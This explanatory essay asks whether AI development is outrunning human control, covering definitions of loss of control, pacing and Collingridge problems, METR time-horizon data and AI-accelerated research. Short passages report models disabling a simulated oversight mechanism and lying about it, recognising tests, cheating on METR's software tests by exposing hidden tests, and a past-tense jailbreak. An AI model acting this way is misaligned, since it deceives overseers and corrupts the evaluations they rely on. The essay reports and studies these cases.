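# Is AI development outrunning human control? Speed, safeguards and the balance between progress and security

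## What the claim says, and the ideas behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks people associate with thinking, such as writing, translating, programming and planning. The present debate centres on general-purpose systems, in which the same model can summarise a contract, debug a program and answer questions about chemistry. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most frontier models, which are models among the most capable of their time. Many people, including the heads of some of these companies, say that AI is developing faster than people can control it.

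In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that humanity will soon hold "almost unimaginable power" and that it is unclear whether its social, political and technological systems are mature enough to use it. In November 2026 TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, reported similar worries among employees and leaders of the major AI companies. It also reported opposing views. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown and fears centralised control of AI more, because nearly everything people read will reach them through AI. President Trump stresses winning the AI race against China and has chosen a voluntary arrangement, in which American intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release, rather than a binding rule for the whole industry.

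In this debate, control means people's ability to direct, check, correct and stop an AI system. Some of it is technical, such as a filter or an off switch. The rest is governance, which covers the laws, public bodies, company rules and agreements people use to decide how to build and use AI.

### The argument in four steps

The claim sounds like a single observation about speed, but it contains an argument:

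1. AI's capabilities and use grow quickly.
2. The means of control adapt more slowly.
3. The gap lets AI systems act, or lets people use them, in ways that no one can correct in time.
4. So AI development must slow down, or control must speed up.

Each step needs its own evidence. Rising test scores show that capabilities are growing, but not that safeguards have fallen behind, since a company could in principle improve both at the same rate. Laws clearly change more slowly than AI does. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 experts, that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Yet a late law does serious harm only if nothing else provides the same protection in the meantime and the damage is hard to repair. A company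 that takes a week to withdraw a faulty update is also slow, but the delay usually does little harm. The claim therefore depends heavily on whether safeguards arrive "in time", and most of the disagreement between worried and unworried experts is about that.

The conclusion also depends on a judgement about what people ought to do, which measurements of speed can't provide. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in an American law journal, argues that "however fast technology may move, the law must not chase it", because nobody forecasts technology reliably and early laws bring hidden harms. These include biased enforcement and regulatory capture, in which the regulated firms come to steer the regulator. A reader can accept the difference in speed and still reject the remedy on these grounds. The two remedies, pacing development and speeding up control, also differ. Pacing means deliberately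 slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safeguards can keep up. Speeding up control might mean better tests or more engineers at the regulator, and someone who opposes pacing may want both of these.

### How developers make a model, and what turns it into an agent

Frontier models are hard to control in large part because nobody writes their behaviour line by line, the way programmers write the instructions of ordinary software.

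A model is a network of simple calculating units. The strengths of the connections between them, called weights or parameters, number in the billions or trillions. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network huge amounts of text, images and sound and have it predict, for instance, the next word of a passage. When it predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. Bengio and colleagues describe this process as running for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has very broad knowledge but no settled way of using it.

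Post-training then shapes what the model does with that knowledge. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an attempt, a reward signal scores it, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from people who judge the answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program works or a sum is correct.

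The score is a stand-in for what the developer wants. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Alignment is the degree to which a system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend, and in both experiments training left an unintended gap between the two. Developers may miss such gaps when they inspect the weights, because the methods for tracing an output back to its causes inside the network are still unreliable.

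On its own, a model only produces output. It becomes part of an agent when developers add software that passes its output to tools, such as a browser or a command line, feeds the results back to the model, and repeats the cycle until the task is finished. An agent with a browser and a credit card can buy the wrong plane ticket, while a chatbot without tools can only give bad advice about flights.

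Agents work mainly in the online world, which some public statements call virtual space. It consists of the digital spaces where people, agents and machine-made content meet, from websites to immersive virtual worlds. Their actions there can also affect physical places, such as warehouses and laboratories. Amodei lists what a sufficiently capable system could do online with the equipment of any remote worker, including ordering materials, giving directions to people and controlling laboratory equipment through a computer.

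### Four things people mean by "out of control"

AI outruns human control in the mildest sense when a system goes beyond its instructions. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when the researchers confronted them, produced false statements about what they had done. In 2026 some agents broke into real companies' systems.

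People also say that AI is out of control when a developer cannot foresee or cannot stop what its system does. Developers often fail to foresee such behavior. For example, researchers have shown that putting a harmful request into the past tense can get it past a model's safeguards. A company that runs the model on its own computers can still change it or switch it off, even if it did not foresee the problem. But an open-weight model's trained parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter it, and the company cannot recall it.

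The phrase also has a political meaning, that a society cannot set rules in time. This can happen even when AI systems do exactly what their users tell them to do. If a fraudster uses AI to write convincing scam messages, the system is working as its user intends, and any failure is one of governance.

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" in a strict sense, only for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They name three conditions. The systems must be able to undermine control, for example by evading oversight and carrying out long plans against resistance. They must tend to use those abilities to undermine control, either because they are misaligned or because someone directed them to. And people must have deployed them where they have, or can gain, the access to do harm.

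Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* instead uses a graded scale, where level 5 is a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms, with ineffective corrective measures and harm at scale. A graded scale can count a small incident as a small loss of control, which the strict definition excludes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) defends the strict wording for emergency planning because catastrophic cases call for a different urgency, and it treats "extremely costly" and "impossible" as distinct situations that need different preparation. Even the impossible case need not mean extinction, since people could survive but permanently lose their say in what happens.

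Sources also disagree about how to treat a gradual drift away from human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts passively ceding control as loss of control, for instance as AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. Bengio and colleagues treat this passive kind separately and use their three conditions for the active kind, in which AI systems themselves undermine control.

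People arguing about AI often switch between these meanings, but evidence for one does not establish another. Suppose an agent breaks out of a test environment. It has exceeded its instructions, and perhaps its developer did not foresee it. If engineers then notice, stop the agent and repair the damage with bearable effort and harm, they have regained control, and the incident does not meet the strict definition. It is still evidence about two of the conditions, propensity and access. It is weaker evidence about whether any system could resist a determined effort to shut it down, over a long period and in several places at once. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on evidence published before December 2025, judged that systems at that time could not. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* could draw on more evidence, including work on agents with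 high levels of autonomy in cyber operations. It still described the evidence as being about component capabilities, not as proof that current systems can cause a full loss of control.

The inference also fails in the other direction, because a society could lose control without any machine disobeying, by handing over decisions until it could no longer take them back. A record without incidents offers only limited reassurance. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading models now regularly recognise when a prompt is a test, so good behaviour under test may not carry over to ordinary use. They also report that experts remain divided on the strict scenarios. Some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

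### Cultural lag, the dilemma of control and the pacing problem

The complaint that society adapts too late to its inventions is about a century old. In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn called the delay cultural lag. He distinguished material culture (tools, machines, factories, raw materials) from adaptive culture (the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to material conditions). He argued that material conditions usually change first, and that rules that once fitted them well stay in force after they have stopped fitting. He also had reason to expect inventions to accumulate faster over time, because each is a new combination of existing things. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, his theory was that the possible combinations multiply as the stock grows, so the accumulation tends to be exponential.

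His most detailed case was industrial accidents. Farm tools and handicrafts had injured few people. By 1913, according to an estimate he quotes, accidents in American industry were killing about 25,000 workers a year and disabling 700,000 for four weeks or longer. An injured worker still had to sue his employer, and in a survey in Illinois only 53 per cent of those who received compensation had it within two years. Workmen's compensation laws, which made payment almost automatic, suited the new conditions far better. Germany had such a scheme in 1884, so the idea was already available to American states. Ogburn thought the delay arose partly because the workers who needed the change were not the people who passed the laws, and partly because most state legislatures met only every two years. Some of the slowness that people now complain of in AI policy has similarly ordinary causes, and would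 exist even if AI stopped advancing.

Ogburn admitted that a lag is hard to measure. He put the delay in American forest conservation at a quarter of a century or more but could not fix exactly when it began or ended, and he warned that not every proposed reform proves a lag. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* records that later critics attacked the concept as subjective, and says it lasted because it let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial. The criticism also applies to AI. Anyone who says that control lags behind must have some idea of what adequate control would be, and people who disagree about that will measure different gaps.

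Ogburn's theory seems to call for acting earlier, but David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why this is difficult. To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know about them while they can still change the technology, which is rarely the case. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control. Early on, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* restates the point, a technology is still changing shape, and its effects become evident only as people deploy it and build it into their economic and social life. An essay in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes Collingridge on this stage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Later the effects are visible, but the technology has become "so much part of the whole economics and social fabric", as Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem,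 the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him, that controlling it is extremely difficult. Collingridge advised preferring technologies and decisions that stay easy to correct.

Bengio and colleagues describe much the same problem for AI, which they call the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed. Collingridge's version of the problem is sharper for AI because the technology can become hard to change much faster. Cars and plastics took decades to reach that point, but an open-weight model reaches it within an afternoon, when its developer publishes the file.

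The most recent of these ideas is the pacing problem, the tendency of law and oversight to change more slowly than the technology they govern. The American legal scholar Gary Marchant popularized the term in 2011 as co-editor of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. The word "growing" matters because people can plan around a steady five-year lag, but not around one that keeps lengthening. Technology can outpace the law before regulators agree on a position, while they are still settling the text, or after the rules take effect.

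Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma* notes that people also describe Collingridge's issue of timing as a problem of pacing. The two problems overlap but need different solutions. A legislature that could pass a law overnight would solve the pacing problem, but in the early years of a technology it still wouldn't know what the law should contain.

### Does "the law lags behind technology" mean anything?

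Lyria Bennett Moses, a legal scholar at the University of New South Wales, thinks the usual phrase hides more than it explains. In an early article, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, she noted that people who say the law cannot keep up rarely define what keeping up would be, and that most new technologies create no need for it. Killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, added that the picture of a race treats law and technology as if each were a thing at some measurable stage of progress. In place of one lag she found four kinds of legal problem, and AI offers an example of each:

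- A new activity may call for a special law that bans, restricts or encourages it. Railways did, and compulsory testing of frontier models would be such a law.
- It may be uncertain how existing law applies. When an agent causes damage, the responsibility may lie with the developer of the model, the firm that built a product on it or the user, and Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether present liability law can sort this out.
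- An old rule may cover too much or too little. Some AI rules apply only above a certain amount of computing power spent on training. Developers have since learned to raise capability by spending more computing power while the model is in use, and a threshold of that kind misses the gain.
- A rule may rest on a premise that no longer holds. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, expects this to happen to drug approval, where long trials presuppose that candidate drugs often do not work. AI, he thinks, may produce better candidates.

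Different institutions handle these problems. A court can resolve an uncertainty when a case comes before it, and an agency with the right powers can change a threshold, but usually only a legislature can impose a new duty on a whole industry. Bennett Moses therefore put little faith in cleverly worded "technology-neutral" statutes and more in a legal system where agencies, courts and law reform bodies all contribute.

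Her objection refutes the blanket claim that law cannot keep up with AI. Much existing law already applies to AI, and where it does, no one has to wait for new rules. But she wrote that the metaphor "does contain an important insight", because technologies that make new kinds of conduct possible do create legal problems. The narrower claim that remains for AI is that a particular risk has no suitable rule and that general law would act on it too late. This has to be shown separately for each risk. The law of murder, for example, covers every weapon but is applied after the death. Acting afterwards is tolerable for harms that courts can compensate or deter, but much less so for a harm that spreads widely before anyone can bring a case.

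### Amodei on AI and Congress

The essay in which Amodei discusses drug approval is mainly about legislatures, which he compares to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He says that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In the several years that Congress can take to act, he expects AI to go from "an amusing toy" to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei grants that legislatures often have good reasons to be slow, since governments hold grave powers. He still finds the mismatch in speed "very painful", and he judged the first policy responses of 2026 to be at least a year behind.

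His claim about code describes the recent past at companies that include his own. His forecast about geniuses assumes that the scaling laws, the observed pattern that more computing power yields more capable models, will hold for another year or two, and if they do not, Congress has more time than he thinks.

Amodei, citing the Collingridge dilemma, concedes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, or might itself misbehave dangerously, but not what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then, he argues, ran a high risk of imposing pointless requirements "while missing the most crucial sources of actual risk". Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, meant to make safety procedures, test results and serious incidents public so that legislators could target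 later rules better. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to justify binding rules. His main evidence was that Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models, could threaten the security of computer systems.

This concession counts against the simplest version of the four-step argument, in which every year without a law is a year lost, because some of the delay produced information. It is also a problem for Amodei's own position, because legislators in 2026 cannot be sure that they have the right list of dangers either. He proposes writing rules for the dangers now emerging and preparing to add to those rules quickly, but this assumes that legislatures can act with a speed he says they lack. He reports in a footnote that, under the voluntary safety rules at his own company, Anthropic, requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95 per cent of the compliance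 effort, while some of the biggest risks were never on the list. Anthropic can rewrite its list when that happens, but he adds that this is much harder with legislation.

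## How fast AI capabilities are growing, and how much AI speeds its own development

Amodei's forecast of genius-level AI within the time Congress needs to pass a law depends on how fast capabilities are growing and whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. Much of the public evidence on both comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

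### How METR measures a time horizon

Most AI tests produce a percentage score, and once the best models approach 100 per cent the test no longer separates them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's founding paper on the subject, proposed measuring capability in human working time instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

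1. METR assembles self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.
3. It connects the model to tools and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers then check suspicious runs for cheating.
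4. It fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length.
5. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

A person takes about 45 minutes to train a simple classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, and about four hours to train a robust image model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

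One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. Nor does it mean that the model can do everything a professional does in two hours. METR's human testers start each task without knowing the project, so they are more like new hires than experienced staff. Even within METR's test suite, length explains only part of a task's difficulty. In METR's analysis of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results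 on the rest.

Because success falls so gradually with task length, horizons at higher success rates are much shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success and only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Those two numbers imply a k of about 0.6 in the formula, which would put 95 per cent success at tasks of about two minutes. That last figure is an extrapolation, and METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure such high reliability.

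The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's chart ignores reliability, which he considers the main weakness of generative AI. He is right about the level of capability, since today's models belong much lower on the chart if only dependable work counts. But METR finds very similar growth trends at success rates of 50 and 80 per cent, so these data give no reason to expect slower growth in dependable work.

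### From minutes to more than a working day

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons. The first five rows of the table below come from that update and may be slightly high, because in March METR corrected an error that had raised recent models' values by up to a fifth. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

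| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | METR |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | Lee |
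| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | 11.3 to over 270 hours | no reliable value | The Decoder |

The horizon's estimated doubling time depends on the starting date and the choice of tasks. The founding paper reported a doubling about every seven months since 2019. The January update gives nearly the same figure for the whole period, 196 days, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day estimate and none for the 89-day estimate. On the old task suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days rather than 89. Later estimates are about four months.

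The horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year if it doubles every seven months, eightfold if it doubles every four months, and about seventeenfold if it doubles every 89 days. Suppose that Opus 4.6 really could do 12-hour tasks in February 2026 and that a working month has 167 hours. If the trend continued, models would reach month-long tasks in spring 2028 at the seven-month rate, in spring 2027 at the four-month rate, and around January 2027 at the 89-day rate.

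Values above 16 hours are unreliable because METR has too few tasks of that length. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50 per cent of the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on five and estimated the rest. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so few were left to set an upper limit on its estimate, and the uncertainty interval extended to 66 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

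Cheating makes the newest readings even less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The estimate is either 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR counts such runs, and METR considers neither number reliable. It still judged that the model was not far above others of its time.

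METR released a harder set of tests in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on public models and how far they could speed up AI research and development (R&D). The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where the work calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR still sees improvement, rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier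 were clearly below it.

This history is also a small piece of evidence for the second step of the four-step argument, that the means of control adapt more slowly. METR doubled its number of long tasks in January 2026, but in May it warned that the newest model had reached the suite's limit. It did not publish harder tests until November, so for about half a year the best-known measure of AI progress could not assess the best models.

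### What the Epoch Capabilities Index adds, and what both measures leave out

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, covers a broader range of benchmarks and combines the results into a single score. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, which lets Epoch compare models that were never run on the same benchmarks. The best score has risen by roughly 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, faster than before.

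So the index rises in a roughly straight line while time horizons rise exponentially. These trends don't contradict each other, because the index and METR's chart use different units. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI is an interval scale, on which each extra unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. If he is right, neither curve can show whether AI itself is "improving exponentially", but each can still show whether progress is faster or slower than its own past trend. The two measures sometimes differ on that too. Claude Mythos Preview seemed to break from the trend on METR's chart, but Marcus points out that it was not far off trend on the ECI.

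Estimates of how fast AI capabilities are growing, and of how much AI speeds its own development, depend heavily on work that a computer can check. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have focused their training on these fields, where reinforcement learning can use automatic checks. Epoch therefore warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up in the same way. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tried similar estimates on other kinds of tasks, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends, though the time horizons varied widely between fields.

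METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites METR's own list of how they differ from real work: they don't require dealing with other agents, seldom limit resources and seldom penalise mistakes. He thinks that because of these faults, and a small and biased sample of human testers, we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace workers. That goes too far, because the same imperfect test can still show that one model does much better than another. But his criticism is a reason not to treat a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of an employee's work, and METR agrees. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically.

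### How AI could speed up its own development

Most of the work at frontier AI companies is software and experiments, the areas where AI has improved most. This raises the possibility of recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each generation of AI helps build a better one. In full recursive self-improvement, no human takes part. A simple growth equation shows when such a loop would speed up and when it would slow down.

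Let A be efficiency, meaning how much capability developers get out of a given amount of computing power, and let E be all the research effort they have put in so far. Suppose that

A = E^r

so that each doubling of total effort brings r doublings of efficiency. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Twice the efficiency then buys twice as much research per month, so effort accumulates at a rate proportional to A. Putting the two together gives

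growth rate of A = constant × A^(1 − 1/r)

If r is 1, the exponent is zero and efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate. If r is above 1, each gain brings the next one sooner. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than AI adds researchers, and growth slows.

For a worked example, assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

| Doubling of efficiency | Time it takes if r = 1.2 | Time it takes if r = 0.8 |
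|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 2nd | 10.7 months | 14.3 months |
| 3rd | 9.5 months | 17.0 months |
| 5th | 7.6 months | 24.0 months |
| 7th | 6.0 months | 33.9 months |

Five doublings, a 32-fold gain, take about four years in the first case and a little more than seven in the second. If the equation kept holding with r = 1.2, efficiency would become infinite after about nine years. This is impossible, so at some point r would have to fall or another limit would have to slow the growth.

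The example's simplifications mostly favour the loop. People still do part of the research, so doubling the efficiency of AI does not double the total effort. Experiments also need chips, and adding more AI assistants helps little if they are all waiting for the same ones. The value of r probably changes too, as researchers use up the easy improvements. On the other hand, companies keep buying chips, which would keep progress going even with r below 1.

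The equation also distinguishes a one-time speedup of research by AI from a loop that feeds itself. People often confuse the two. If a company gave every researcher an AI assistant and its pace doubled, r could be either 0.8 or 1.2. The difference would appear later, in whether each further improvement shortened the wait for the next. In July 2026 METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September that the loops were not yet self-sustaining.

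### What Anthropic's own figures show

Anthropic has published self-reported figures on its use of AI. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 paper, the company stated that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into its shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged in May. By a later Anthropic count, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind that count.

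None of these numbers measures how much faster the models improve. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts quantity and not quality. Coding is also only part of a researcher's work. If it takes half of the researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, while the other half (choosing questions, waiting for experiments, interpreting results) stays the same, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

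Employees' estimates are no more reliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. By October, staff using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity doesn't show how fast a whole company is moving.

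Anthropic's official statements were much more modest. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered an overall factor above two plausible. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, again reported no sustained twofold acceleration.

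### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The METR team would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and its members disagreed among themselves. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including test scores of unreleased models.

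The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the gap between 1.4 and 1.9 may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

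In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that when unreleased internal models are included, the data no longer fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend, though public models alone can still be read that way. He notes that including the internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, another Anthropic model. Outsiders who rely on public releases may therefore notice an acceleration some months late.

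METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present speed-up, and says other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant rather than by doing research on its own, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

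METR lists reasons it could be wrong in either direction. The index mostly covers tasks that are easy to verify, and Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. But some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and more automation could raise them again. METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress within twelve months. It was not confident in this finding and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

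The public can check little of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing what drives the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster, and he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He shares many of METR's conclusions but added that it's hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research.

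The investigation supports a one-time gain much better than it supports a value of r above 1 in the growth equation. A single year of faster progress at one company, with people still directing the research, could come from either kind of process. METR saw data on efficiency gains in Anthropic's algorithms, which bear directly on r, but outsiders cannot estimate r from the published version. The investigation matters more for assessing the company's earlier assurances. METR thought the public August report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

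### What happens when agents do research

Direct tests of research agents show less dramatic results. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps since May 2024. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each further one per cent improvement costs people about $2,500 in working time. It then had six AI models try to improve a version that was already highly tuned, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run.

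In this contest, where results can be timed, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when checked. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. The contest's maintainer thought that around 70 per cent of the AI-generated ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many were not very original. The newer models' better results fit the rapid growth on other tests, but their gains were still small for the money spent.

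Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Two cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, but they point to the same weakness as METR's evaluation-design task, where the models could carry out the work but did not produce something experts wanted to use.

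The technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks this weakness undermines the usual forecasts. He compares benchmark horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. He says the horizon at 80 per cent success on OpenAI's own tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies, so the gap is widening. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

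The data matter because they come from the kind of work that a feedback loop would have to automate. But four or five months is a short period, and employees may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hold down the measured success rate. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because Anthropic has not published comparable detail, so his evidence and METR's come mostly from different companies. They also measure different things. Anthropic could be making faster progress on well-specified tasks while OpenAI's agents still struggle with messy ones. METR limits its twofold estimate to well-specified tasks and is unsure how far the acceleration extends beyond them.

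### Why forecasters disagree

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, meaning he now thinks it is as likely to arrive before mid-2028 as after. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his own median earlier by a similar amount.

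METR's November findings persuaded some people that even this was too slow. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extends Anthropic's internal figures and projects that Claude will lead research there by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Both extrapolations assume that the last parts of AI research will be automated as quickly as the first. The judgement tasks described above are a reason to doubt that, because companies would automate the easy parts first.

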